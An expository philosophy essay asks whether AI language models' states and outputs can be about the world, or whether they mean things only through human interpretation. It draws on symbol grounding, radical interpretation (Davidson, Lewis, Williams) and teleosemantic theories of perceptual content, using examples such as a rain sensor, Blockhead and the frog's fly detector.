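# What Fixes the Content of an AI System's States and Sentences: Perception-like Contact with the World or Patterns in Its Inputs

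## What does it take for a machine's state to be about something?

A thought, a sentence or a map is about something outside itself, and it can be right or wrong about that thing. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, or representation, and have long argued over where it comes from in people and animals. The question now arises for artificial systems too, because they produce fluent sentences about weather, chemistry and history, and engineers routinely describe their internal states as representations. Some philosophers hold that such states need something like perception before they can be about the world. Others think statistical patterns in a system's inputs and outputs may be enough.

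Three systems produce the sentence "It is raining in Lagos". A person in Lagos sees rain through a window and says the sentence. On a roof nearby, water closes a circuit in a sensor, which plays a recording of the same words. A language model that has only ever received text outputs them in reply to a typed question. If it is not raining there, an English speaker will take the sentence to be false whichever system produced it. But the systems differ in how they are connected to the rain. The person's statement expresses a belief that came from seeing it. The sensor responded to water, and would have responded the same way to water from a garden hose. Today's rain had no effect on the model, whose output came from patterns in text that people wrote earlier. Does anything about the sensor or the model make its output about rain, or is it about rain only because a listener interprets it that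 way?

### Content and error

The content of a state or sentence is what it is about, and so what would make it correct or incorrect. Whether a belief is true depends on both its content and the facts. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather and on its being about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot could be false on the same sunny day.

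A state misrepresents when its content does not match the world. Many philosophers consider the capacity for such error essential to representation because it distinguishes a representation from a mere effect. The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which can be false, with smoke in an unspoiled forest and the spots measles causes, which cannot. The smoke means fire only in the sense that there must have been a fire, and the spots mean measles in the same way.

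By itself, the current in the rain sensor is like smoke. It flows when water bridges the contacts, whether the water comes from rain or a hose. We can say the hose causes an error only if we have reason to think the current is supposed to indicate rain rather than water in general. In this case we do, because somebody installed the sensor to detect rain. The recording likewise gets its meaning from English speakers, and the percent sign from convention. Philosophers call this derived meaning. A person's thoughts do not seem to need such intentions or conventions to have meaning, and a theory that explains their content without circularity cannot appeal to other meaningful states.

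Theories of this kind belong to metasemantics. A semantic theory of English pairs "It is raining in Lagos" with the condition that rain is falling in Lagos at the time of speaking. A metasemantic theory states which facts give the sentence that condition, and the same question arises for a state of a brain or a network. The encyclopedia's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with two anthropologists, one who catalogues a community's table manners and one who asks how any set of manners comes to govern a group. For machines, the metasemantic question has two parts: why a state has any content, and why it has that content rather than some other.

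When rain scatters light onto a retina and nerve cells fire, the light on the retina is the proximal (near) cause of the firing and the rain is the distal (far) cause. The causal chain alone does not settle whether the firing is about the rain or the light. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with the example of a dog, the light it reflects and the image on the eye. For the roof sensor, the proximal cause is water on the plate. For the language model, it is a string of text, and the chain from that text back to any rain runs through people who saw the weather and wrote about it.

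None of this implies understanding or consciousness. Cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges are good candidates for states with content, yet nobody thinks the cells understand anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can have states about the world, but explicitly leave open whether the models understand language or have minds. In *Language Writ Large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2024) holds that such models lack the necessary connection to the world. He also treats feeling as a further problem that would remain even for a robot with every human capacity.

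### From text to tokens and vectors

Some language models are trained only on text, and they take in and produce only text. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) asks whether such a model can represent anything and, if so, what. Many current systems also take in images or operate tools, but the text-only model isolates the question of whether text alone can be enough for representation.

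Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers that engineers call an embedding. At this stage "Lagos" gets the same vector wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of information from other positions in the text, so the vector for "Lagos" can come out differently in a passage about Nigeria and in one about the Algarve, where a Portuguese town has the same name. From the result the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given everything so far:

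P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

Pre-training sets the numerical weights that govern all this. The training algorithm takes a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If "Lagos" follows "It is raining in" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. After the model has trained on trillions of words, its vectors for tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as "rain" and "drizzle", lie close together. The procedure never checks the actual weather, so if a training text contains "It is raining in Lagos",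 "Lagos" counts as the correct next token whether or not it was raining there when someone wrote the sentence.

Post-training changes the standard of success. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Engineers then train it further on sample conversations, people's rankings of its answers, and sometimes results that a program can check. A rater who marks down a false statement about Lagos applies a standard that depends at least in part on what Lagos is like.

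Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because pre-training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The inference fails because models also go through post-training, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. This removes one quick argument against content in language models, but it does not settle what their states are about, since a system could have many abilities beyond prediction while its states were about nothing but text.

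### The symbol grounding problem

The worry is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. An outsider can interpret everything such a program does, but the interpretation is "parasitic" on meanings in the outsider's head. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

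Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each time the learner looks up unknown characters, the definition consists of more unknown characters. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, whose position is closer to that of a purely symbolic program.

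The learner would need surprisingly little outside help, according to *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), which Harnad co-wrote. About 10% of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the others. A much smaller set, about 1% of the dictionary, is also enough, and there are a huge number of such sets. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, puts the smallest set at around 1,000 words. Most words can therefore get their connection to the world through definitions. The words in the smallest set cannot, and a learner who has none of them gains nothing from the definitions of the rest.

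Harnad posed the grounding problem for classical symbols, whose shapes are arbitrary, whereas the position of a language model's vector reflects how people use a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this difference but argue that the problem remains, because the relations among the vectors for "rain", "umbrella" and "flood" are still only relations among vectors. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone.

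Harnad's own solution was to ground words in sensory input. A system would first form analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto its sense organs. It would then learn to detect the features that reliably distinguish each category from similar ones, such as horses from mules and donkeys. Elementary words would name these categories. The system could then define other words by description, such as "drizzle" as "light rain".

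Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this moves the question without answering it. They separate five relations that researchers have called grounding. Sensorimotor grounding ties the representation of a word to sensory or motor representations in the same system: "rain" to the look of a streaked window or the sound of a tin roof. Relational grounding ties it to other words. Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they are using a word in the same way, and epistemic grounding ties language to a store of information such as a weather database. Each of these connects one representation with another. Only referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about. (They allow an exception for words like "and", whose logical relations may exhaust their meaning.)

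For the person at the window, the word "rain" might connect to a visual state that occurs when rain is in view. That link doesn't explain why the visual state is about rain rather than a pattern of grey streaks on the retina. Perhaps the state resembles rain in some way, but then the word and the visual state are about rain because of that resemblance rather than because of the link between them.

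In the 2023 reply, Harnad said that grounding had always meant the capacity to recognise and manipulate a word's referents in the world, not a link between inner items. A robot could have that capacity, on Harnad's view, and a text-only model could not. The correction is fair, since Harnad's proposal does involve more than inner pictures. But recognition presupposes a standard of correctness. Someone who says "rain" when it rains and also when a neighbour hoses the roof may be recognising rain and sometimes getting it wrong, or recognising falling water and never getting it wrong. The record of responses fits both descriptions. Giving a machine a camera or a hand would not settle which such description is true of it.

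### Where content might come from

One answer appeals to perception-like states, which are internal states that respond to something in the environment and have the function of doing so, whether or not they are conscious. Two theories give perception a central place. On radical interpretation, a system's beliefs and desires are those that make best sense of it, given its evidence and its actions, and perception supplies the evidence. On teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it, or the system that makes or uses it, to do. Both theories apply easily to the person at the window. The sensor responds to rain, but its function comes from whoever installed it. The text-only model seems at first to have no perception-like states, but Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantic conditions to argue that it can still have states about the world, with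 human writers as the link.

A second answer is that a state's content depends on patterns in the system's inputs and outputs. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. On their account, meaning comes from a concept's relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Iwan Williams explores another role for patterns, in which relations among a model's internal states might mirror relations among things outside it. Patterns in text may also trace back to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people write about rain partly because it rains, so the weather affects what text contains. However, a state that correlates with rain also correlates with clouds, umbrellas and the word "rain", and Landau and Keren argue that correlation alone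 cannot determine which of its correlates a state represents.

Meaning could also pass to a model from human speakers. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the idea that even novel machine text may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. A related view starts from Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to an initial naming. A speaker who knows almost nothing about Lagos can therefore still refer to it. If this is right, the model's sentence could be about Lagos in roughly the way the recording is, even if no state inside the model is about anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) objects that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald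 also raise the difficulty that models sometimes appear to coin new names, which have no earlier human use to inherit their reference from.

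## Why does radical interpretation need perception?

If a model's sentences inherit their meaning from human speakers, something else has to explain why the speakers' words and thoughts have content. Radical interpretation, which credits people with the beliefs and desires that make best sense of them, is one such explanation. Suppose someone looks out of a window and picks up an umbrella. A belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry would make sense of this. So would a belief that it is sunny and a desire to carry an umbrella in sunshine. The obvious reason to prefer the first pair is that the person has just seen rain, but this assumes that their perception already has content.

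### What the interpreter has to go on

Donald Davidson posed the problem of radical interpretation in a 1973 paper. An interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and knows almost nothing about what the speaker believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter begins by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances. For example, speakers might hold "Asa runs" true when Asa runs and not otherwise. The interpreter then looks for a finite set of rules, such as "'Asa' refers to Asa", that together entail the conditions under which each sentence is true.

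People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knew the meanings could work out the beliefs, and vice versa, but at the start the interpreter knows neither. Davidson responds with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as consistent and mostly right. If people assent to an unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining, because under most other interpretations they would be repeatedly wrong.

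In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) turned radical interpretation into a question about what beliefs and meanings are. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his past, and what he would do in other circumstances. We have to work out from this what Karl believes, desires and means. The all-knowing investigator only dramatises the problem. Lewis's real question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the limits of actual interpreters do not affect it. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* uses bees as an example. We should not deny that they perceive ultraviolet colours merely because our eyes cannot detect them.

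Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation, and two of them mainly determine which beliefs and desires to assign to Karl, the person being interpreted. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic version, the act Karl performs should have the highest expected utility, which is the average value to him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Under Lewis's version of the principle of charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, even where that is false. Ideally, the same inductive method would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his.

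The other constraints mostly concern language. Lewis preferred to determine Karl's attitudes before the meanings of his words, because he thought a method like Davidson's gave too much weight to speech and too little to other behaviour. Lewis's approach can therefore apply to creatures without language, whereas Davidson held that only speakers have beliefs.

In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct", not merely evidence of what Karl believes. To believe something is to be assigned that belief by the best scheme for one's kind. The reference to kinds allows for malfunction. In a certain model of Texas Instruments calculator, one hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A defective calculator in the same state also has the number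 in the register, even if the state does something else in that machine. If several schemes tie for best, there is no fact of the matter wherever they disagree. Lewis did not believe that perfect ties could leave our beliefs, desires and truth conditions open. He thought a proof that they could would show only that we had missed a constraint.

### The permutation problem

A simple construction produces ties between interpretations of what words refer to. Suppose a language has three names, "Accra", "Lomé" and "Lagos", and only Lagos is rainy. Accra is furthest west and Lagos furthest east. A function f swaps Lagos with Accra and leaves Lomé alone. A twisted interpretation applies f to the city each name normally refers to, and to the cities or pairs of cities each predicate is normally true of.

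| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Lagos" | Lagos | Accra |
| "Accra" | Accra | Lagos |
| "Lomé" | Lomé | Lomé |
| "is rainy" | Lagos | Accra |
| "is west of" | (Accra, Lomé), (Accra, Lagos), (Lomé, Lagos) | (Lagos, Lomé), (Lagos, Accra), (Lomé, Accra) |

"Lagos is rainy" is still true, since "Lagos" now names Accra and "is rainy" now applies to Accra. "Accra is rainy" is still false, since "Accra" now names Lagos and "is rainy" no longer applies to Lagos. "Lomé is west of Lagos" is true because the pair (Lomé, Accra) is on the new list.

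The proof for all other sentences has three steps:

1. Suppose a name stood for the object a, and a predicate applied to the objects in a set E. The name now stands for f(a), and the predicate applies to f(x) for every x in E. Since f never sends two objects to the same place, f(a) is in the new set exactly when a was in E. The same reasoning works for pairs, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value.
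2. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so these sentences keep theirs too.
3. An object x met a given condition before exactly when f(x) meets it now, and every object is f of something. So if something met the condition before, something meets it now, and likewise for everything.

The twisted interpretation also works when the weather changes. On this interpretation, "is rainy" applies to any city that f pairs with a rainy one, so "Lagos is rainy" is true in exactly the situations in which it rains in Lagos. Facts about when people hold the sentence true therefore fit the twisted and ordinary interpretations equally well.

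Davidson accepted this consequence. According to J. Robert G. Williams's *Davidson on reference* (2012), Davidson thought that there was no fact of the matter about what any word refers to, and that reference was only a device for working out when sentences are true. Jackman argues in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle* that radical interpretation does not lead to this indeterminacy, because a theory of truth is only one part of a larger theory of a speaker's behaviour. Williams concludes in *The price of inscrutability* (2008) that the consequences of accepting such indeterminacy are too damaging.

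Lewis's solution was to prefer simpler interpretations. "Is rainy" is simpler than "is paired by f with a rainy city". But simplicity depends on vocabulary, and a language could have a short word for the second property. Lewis therefore measured simplicity by the length of a definition in terms of fundamental physical properties. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, considers this the best reply available to a theory like Lewis's, but argues that it could still pick the wrong referents if the world were complex enough and the language simple enough.

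### Starting from perception and action

Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), starts from perceptions and actions that already have content, which he calls source intentionality, rather than from light, sound and bodily movement, as Lewis did. He then uses interpretation to derive the content of beliefs and desires from them. Interpretation therefore does not have to explain the content of perception. Williams explains that with Karen Neander's theory that a perceptual state is about what it has the function of responding to.

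Adam Pautz's *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) illustrates the account with Sally, an early human without language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Her perception has the content that something red and round is there, and her decision has the content that she will move her hand in a certain direction. Two inner states, one functioning as a belief and the other as a desire, link the perception to the decision. We could interpret the first as the belief that a lump of mud is there and the second as the desire to eat mud. These fit together well and explain why she reaches out, but what she sees gives her reason to believe that a tomato is there, not that mud is.

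The mud interpretation respects structural rationality, which is how well a thinker's attitudes fit together and fit the thinker's choices. But it violates substantive rationality, which includes responding properly to evidence, generalising sensibly from experience and, for Williams, being moral. The correct interpretation is the one that makes Sally most rational in both ways. Perception is needed because without evidence that has content, it would be no more reasonable for Sally to believe in the tomato than in the mud.

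Williams also assumes that human thinkers have a language of thought, a system of inner states built from recurring word-like parts. Interpretation assigns contents to those parts, which allows a new version of the permutation problem. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that people form general beliefs because these would explain what they have observed. A generalisation about rainy cities can explain such observations, but one about cities that the permutation f pairs with rainy ones cannot, so the permuted interpretation makes the thinker less reasonable. Lewis's preference for natural properties then follows from rationality and needs no separate principle.

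The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects that this works only in a cooperative world. Suppose Sally sees that red balls always turn upwards and concludes that this is a law, but a hidden demon is hitting them with a racket. Colour explains nothing in this world, so Dickie asks why it would be more reasonable for Sally to think about red than about some twisted property. Williams replies that Sally's belief is justified although it is false, because an explanation can be good even when the evidence is misleading.

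### The world outside the bubble

Even when the contents of perception and action are fixed, structural rationality leaves much about an agent's beliefs and desires open. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops a puzzle that Lewis sketched in 1984. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. On the ordinary interpretation, Karl thinks he lives in a world like ours and wants to be rich in it. On a deviant one, he thinks there is only void outside a "bubble" around him that contains everything he perceives and does, and he wants to be rich in that world.

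Some invented numbers show why we cannot use Karl's choices to decide between the two. In each cell, the first number is Karl's credence (degree of belief) that the situation is actual, and the second is how much he values it.

| Situation | Ordinary interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal world, Karl hits the seesaw and gets the money | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, 0 |
| Void outside the bubble, Karl hits it and gets the money | 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 10 |
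| Normal world, Karl does nothing | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| Void outside the bubble, Karl does nothing | 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 0 |

On the ordinary interpretation, Karl is 98% confident (0.49 out of 0.50) of an outcome worth 10 if he hits the seesaw, so hitting it is worth 9.8 to him. On the deviant interpretation, hitting it is also worth 9.8, but because he is 98% confident of being rich in a bubble if he does. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both interpretations. Later evidence won't distinguish them either, because whatever Karl sees would look the same in a normal world and in its bubble twin, so each new observation rules out both worlds or neither.

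This calculation uses evidential decision theory, which weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by the agent's credence in background conditions that the act cannot influence, such as whether there is void outside the bubble. Williams noticed that Lewis's sketch, which swaps a world with its twin, can fail on causal decision theory. If we swap only the top two rows, Karl's credence in the void becomes 0.5 and the value of hitting the seesaw drops to 5. But if we swap the bottom rows as well, as in the table, his credence in the void is 0.98 and the value returns to 9.8. Williams proves that a wholesale swap like this always preserves the expected utility of every act, so the puzzle arises on both theories.

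The deviant interpretation changes what Karl believes as well as what his words refer to, and the beliefs it gives him are true in different circumstances. If both interpretations were correct, there would be no fact of the matter about whether he ever thinks about distant galaxies, rather than about a bubble in which there only appear to be some.

How much the puzzle leaves open depends on what perception is about. If Karl's visual evidence includes the stars themselves, the bubble extends to the stars. If his evidence consists only of patterns of sensation, and his actions only of inner efforts, the bubble contains only Karl, and his choices and evidence would not settle whether he has any beliefs about an external world. Radical interpretation therefore needs perceptions that are already about things in the environment because, as Williams puts it, "you can't get out more than you put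 in". It needs something more to settle which thoughts are about things beyond what is perceived.

Williams adds substantive rationality as a constraint on interpretation. Nothing Karl has seen suggests that the world stops at the edge of the bubble. A reasonable person expects unobserved places to resemble observed ones in many ways, so the ordinary interpretation makes Karl more reasonable. Lewis's charity principle, which includes a shared inductive method, also supports this interpretation, although Lewis himself appealed to natural properties to answer the puzzle.

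### Could thought inherit its content from perception?

David Chalmers argues in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that Williams doesn't need to assume anything about how reasonable Karl is, because perception and structural rationality are enough to solve the puzzle. Suppose Karl can perceive objects up to 100 metres away, and his perception represents some of them as a metre apart. If his concept of a metre has the same content as the corresponding element of his perception, he can combine it with a number and think that there are objects 200 metres away. That thought is about a place outside the bubble, and it would be false if there were only void there. Colour concepts and others like them could fill in the details.

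Chalmers offers several ways for thought to inherit content from perception. The two might share a vocabulary. Even if they do not, people commonly take what they see at face value, moving from perceiving a certain shade of red to judging that the thing is that shade. We could require an interpretation to treat this step as preserving content.

Chalmers also doubts that substantive rationality has much to do with what makes someone a thinker. We can easily imagine people with no morals and, with a little more effort, people who never learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who accepts "if A then B" and "A" but regularly rejects "B". Chalmers takes this as evidence that logic and means-end reasoning matter more to having beliefs than induction or morality do. This seems right about what we can imagine, but it is weaker evidence against Williams than it may appear, because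 Williams's theory allows for an unreasonable person, provided that every more reasonable interpretation fits that person's choices and evidence less well.

Williams's main reply concerns the first step of Chalmers's proposal. The theory Williams takes from Neander gives content to a whole perceptual state, such as seeing two trees a metre apart. Chalmers needs a content for the part of the state that represents the distance. The function of this part doesn't seem to settle that content, because it seems to fit two relations equally well. One is S, being a metre apart. The other is S^, which is the same as S inside the bubble but outside it holds between objects two metres apart. The function comes from the history of the perceiver and its ancestors. Every pair of objects that ever produced the perceptual state was inside the bubble, and so stood in both relations. The bubble can even include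 everything the ancestors encountered while the visual system was evolving.

Williams says only that there is "a fair chance" that the functions fail to separate the two relations. One might argue that S, unlike S^, explains why the visual system evolved as it did, but this relies on the difference between good and bad explanations, which is close to what Williams uses to choose between interpretations of thought. The dispute depends on whether a theory of perception can give determinate contents to the parts of perceptual states. If it can, Chalmers's solution is simpler.

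Chalmers's own theory has two tiers. Concepts in the first tier, such as those of colour and distance, get their content from perception. Other concepts get theirs from their inferential role, which is how a thinker uses them in inferences. Someone who infers "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" together with "B", means conjunction by "and" because that content makes the inferences valid. Chalmers points out that Williams explains several concepts in much this way. For example, Williams ties the concept of moral wrongness to the inference from judging an act wrong to blaming the person who did it. Chalmers sees no reason not to extend the method to all concepts. He also prefers validity to rationality as the standard, because rationality is a normative notion that a naturalistic theory would also have to explain.

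Williams answers that this requires a general rule for which inferences fix the content of which concept. He knows of no such rule for "cat", "game" or "carburettor", let alone for an octopus's concepts. Radical interpretation does not need one, because it assigns content based on everything the thinker does and infers, taken together. Chalmers admits that it is hard to identify the crucial inferences without assuming the contents they are meant to explain. If all of a thinker's inferences count and the standard is substantive rationality, inferentialism becomes hard to distinguish from radical interpretation, and Williams doubts that the name "inferentialism" would still be useful.

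### The look-up-table machine

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block suggests that an interpreter needs facts about what goes on inside the thinker. Imagine a robot, known as Blockhead, whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. It chooses each action by looking up its entire history of inputs in a vast table. No real machine could hold such a table, since even with only ten possible inputs at each step, covering twenty steps would take more than 10²⁰ entries. But if the robot is possible, it has all of a person's dispositions to behave and, most philosophers agree, none of the person's beliefs. An interpretation based on behaviour alone would have to give it the same beliefs as the person.

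Sally and the look-up machine differ in how their behaviour comes about. Sally's belief that it is raining can send her into a cave if she wants to stay dry, or lead her to put out a bowl if she wants water. In the machine, separate entries produce these two actions, and no single state plays the role of the belief in both. In the 2020 book, Williams therefore required a thinker to have a distinct inner state for each belief.

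Pautz thinks this requirement excludes too much. Imagine an early human whose brain has a separate state for each belief, and a twin with the same experiences and behaviour, produced by a neural network that does not divide into such states. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, the twin surely believes that something red and round is there. If a person's brain switched between the two kinds every hour, the person would notice nothing, and it is hard to accept that their beliefs would vanish and return each time.

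Williams concedes the point in the reply and drops the requirement. The kind of interpretation now has to suit the thinker's internal organisation, so it assigns contents to word-like parts if a creature thinks in sentence-like states, and to maps if it thinks with maps. Williams intends the account to cover octopuses, aliens and future general AI as well as people. It still does not attribute Sally's beliefs to Blockhead, because the interpretation that suits her organisation does not apply to a look-up table.

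Pautz would exclude Blockhead because it is not conscious. Williams replies with a version that has all of Sally's conscious experiences but still chooses what to do from a table, and calls it "as dumb as a toaster". Williams thinks the problem is how the machine's states are organised, which consciousness would not fix. The revised account leaves open how to tell which kind of interpretation suits a given system, a pressing question for a neural network whose states resemble neither sentences nor maps.

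## What makes a perceptual state about one thing and not another?

Williams's account of belief relies on perceptions that already have content, such as Sally's perception of the tomato. But where does that content come from? Her perception may be about the tomato because the tomato caused it, but we still need to explain why it isn't also about a wax tomato or a red ball, either of which could have caused the same perception.

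### Correlation leaves no room for error

Dark clouds carry information about rain because rain is more likely when there are dark clouds. Roughly, a state R carries information about a condition C if

P(C | R) > P(C).

In the 1980s, Fred Dretske used a stricter relation called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, R indicates C on this definition only if C is the case and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one.

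If a state represented whatever reliably caused it, it could never be mistaken, because the cause of any apparent mistake would become part of its content. In the encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat, which seems wrong. But if small foxes can cause this belief as well as cats, then its reliable cause is a cat or a small fox. On this view, that is also what the belief represents, so it is true. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement.

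It does not help to choose the condition with the strongest correlation. Imagine that Joan is in this state 100 times, 95 times because of a cat and five times because of a fox. The probability of a cat, given the state, is 0.95, but the probability of a cat or a fox is 1. As Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out, adding an alternative can never lower the probability:

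P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R).

The same problem affects the claim that neural networks converge on the structure of reality as they grow. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Larger networks tend to agree more by this measure, and a well-known paper on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" suggests that this convergence is the reason. Landau and Keren object that agreement does not determine what either network represents. Two networks that both group small foxes with cats would agree on that grouping whether they were misrepresenting the foxes as cats or correctly representing a category that includes both. Landau and Keren also cite later work in which much of the agreement disappeared once researchers corrected for chance correlations, which become more common as networks grow.

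We could try to count only what causes Joan's belief in good conditions, such as at close range in daylight. But we would have to explain what makes conditions good without defining them as the ones in which she gets things right.

### What a state is for

Biologists distinguish between what a thing does and what it is supposed to do. One function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has this function. On the most common account among teleosemanticists, a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that explains why natural selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Facts about the past alone therefore set a standard that an individual heart can fail to meet.

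Functions can change. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings that were selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Many philosophers also count learning as a kind of selection, because it keeps some responses and drops others according to their effects.

Teleosemantics uses functions to distinguish correct from incorrect representation. If Joan's state has the function of responding to cats, it misrepresents when a fox causes it, however often that happens. But it can be hard to say what something's function is. In Karen Neander's example, an altered form of haemoglobin improved antelopes' uptake of oxygen, which let them climb higher, find better pasture and so live longer. Selection kept the new haemoglobin because of all these effects, and nothing said so far determines which of them is its function.

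### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a frog. Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small, dark and moving passes by, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Such things are often flies, which are food for the frog. But the frog will also snap at a dark pellet thrown past it. This is a mistake if the cells' activity means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

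Fodor argued that selection cannot determine whether a frog's perceptual state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. If all the flies in the frog's habitat were small, dark and moving, and all the small, dark, moving things were flies, then snapping at one would have been exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that the flies' size and darkness did not nourish the frogs. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it leaves the question open because size and darkness were also causes. They explain why the frog's visual cells fired, while nutrition explains why snapping was useful. The main theories disagree about which of these causes determines content.

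Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In a habitat where small dark moving things were always food, the frog's state indicated both, and it indicated food by indicating small dark things, so selection for one was also selection for the other. Dretske noticed a similar problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that they misrepresented where the sediment was, or that they correctly represented the local magnetic field. Part of the difficulty is deciding how far along the causal chain the content lies.

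Dretske's later theory gives learning a larger role. In Shea's illustration, a light indicates a peanut on the right, and an animal learns to reach to the right when the light comes on. The habit persists because there was a peanut there, so the animal's new inner state represents the peanut. By the same reasoning, a frog that had learned to snap because snapping brought it food would represent food. The theory gives no such clear answer for a frog that snaps by instinct.

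Ruth Millikan explains what a state is about by how it is used. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates the idea with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively, because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present. In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the producer of the signal and the monkeys that respond are its consumers.

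The frog's visual system is also a producer, and the system that controls its tongue is a consumer. The content of the signal between them is whatever had to be present when the signal occurred for the consumer to do, in the usual way, what led selection to keep it. Selection kept the consumer because it fed frogs, which required food to be present, so the signal means that there is frog food at a certain place. It would mean this even if only one snap in ten had caught anything, provided that those catches explain why the system survived.

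Many other things can spoil a meal, such as a disease carried by the fly or a crow waiting nearby. Millikan says the signal could mean "healthy food with no crow about" only if the frog's eyes received some sign of disease or crows, and they do not. It is not clear that this is enough, because if most of the flies were healthy, the light they reflected carried information about healthy food in much the same way as it did about food.

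Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimus. A mutation gives them an inner state that responds to red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorfs in that direction. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk right up to a red flag planted among them. Pietroski concludes that the state means red. Millikan accepts the surprising result and argues that a state can represent a property that does not cause it. For example, a tortoise might recognise a plant as food even though it cannot see that the plant is nutritious.

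Neander agrees with Pietroski. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it was selected to respond to, and a system responds to something only if that thing causes it to change. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so it cannot have been selected for that sensitivity. It was sensitive to a combination of size, darkness and movement, so the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made no perceptual error. Frogs can still misperceive, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, attack an experimenter's hand and even their own legs.

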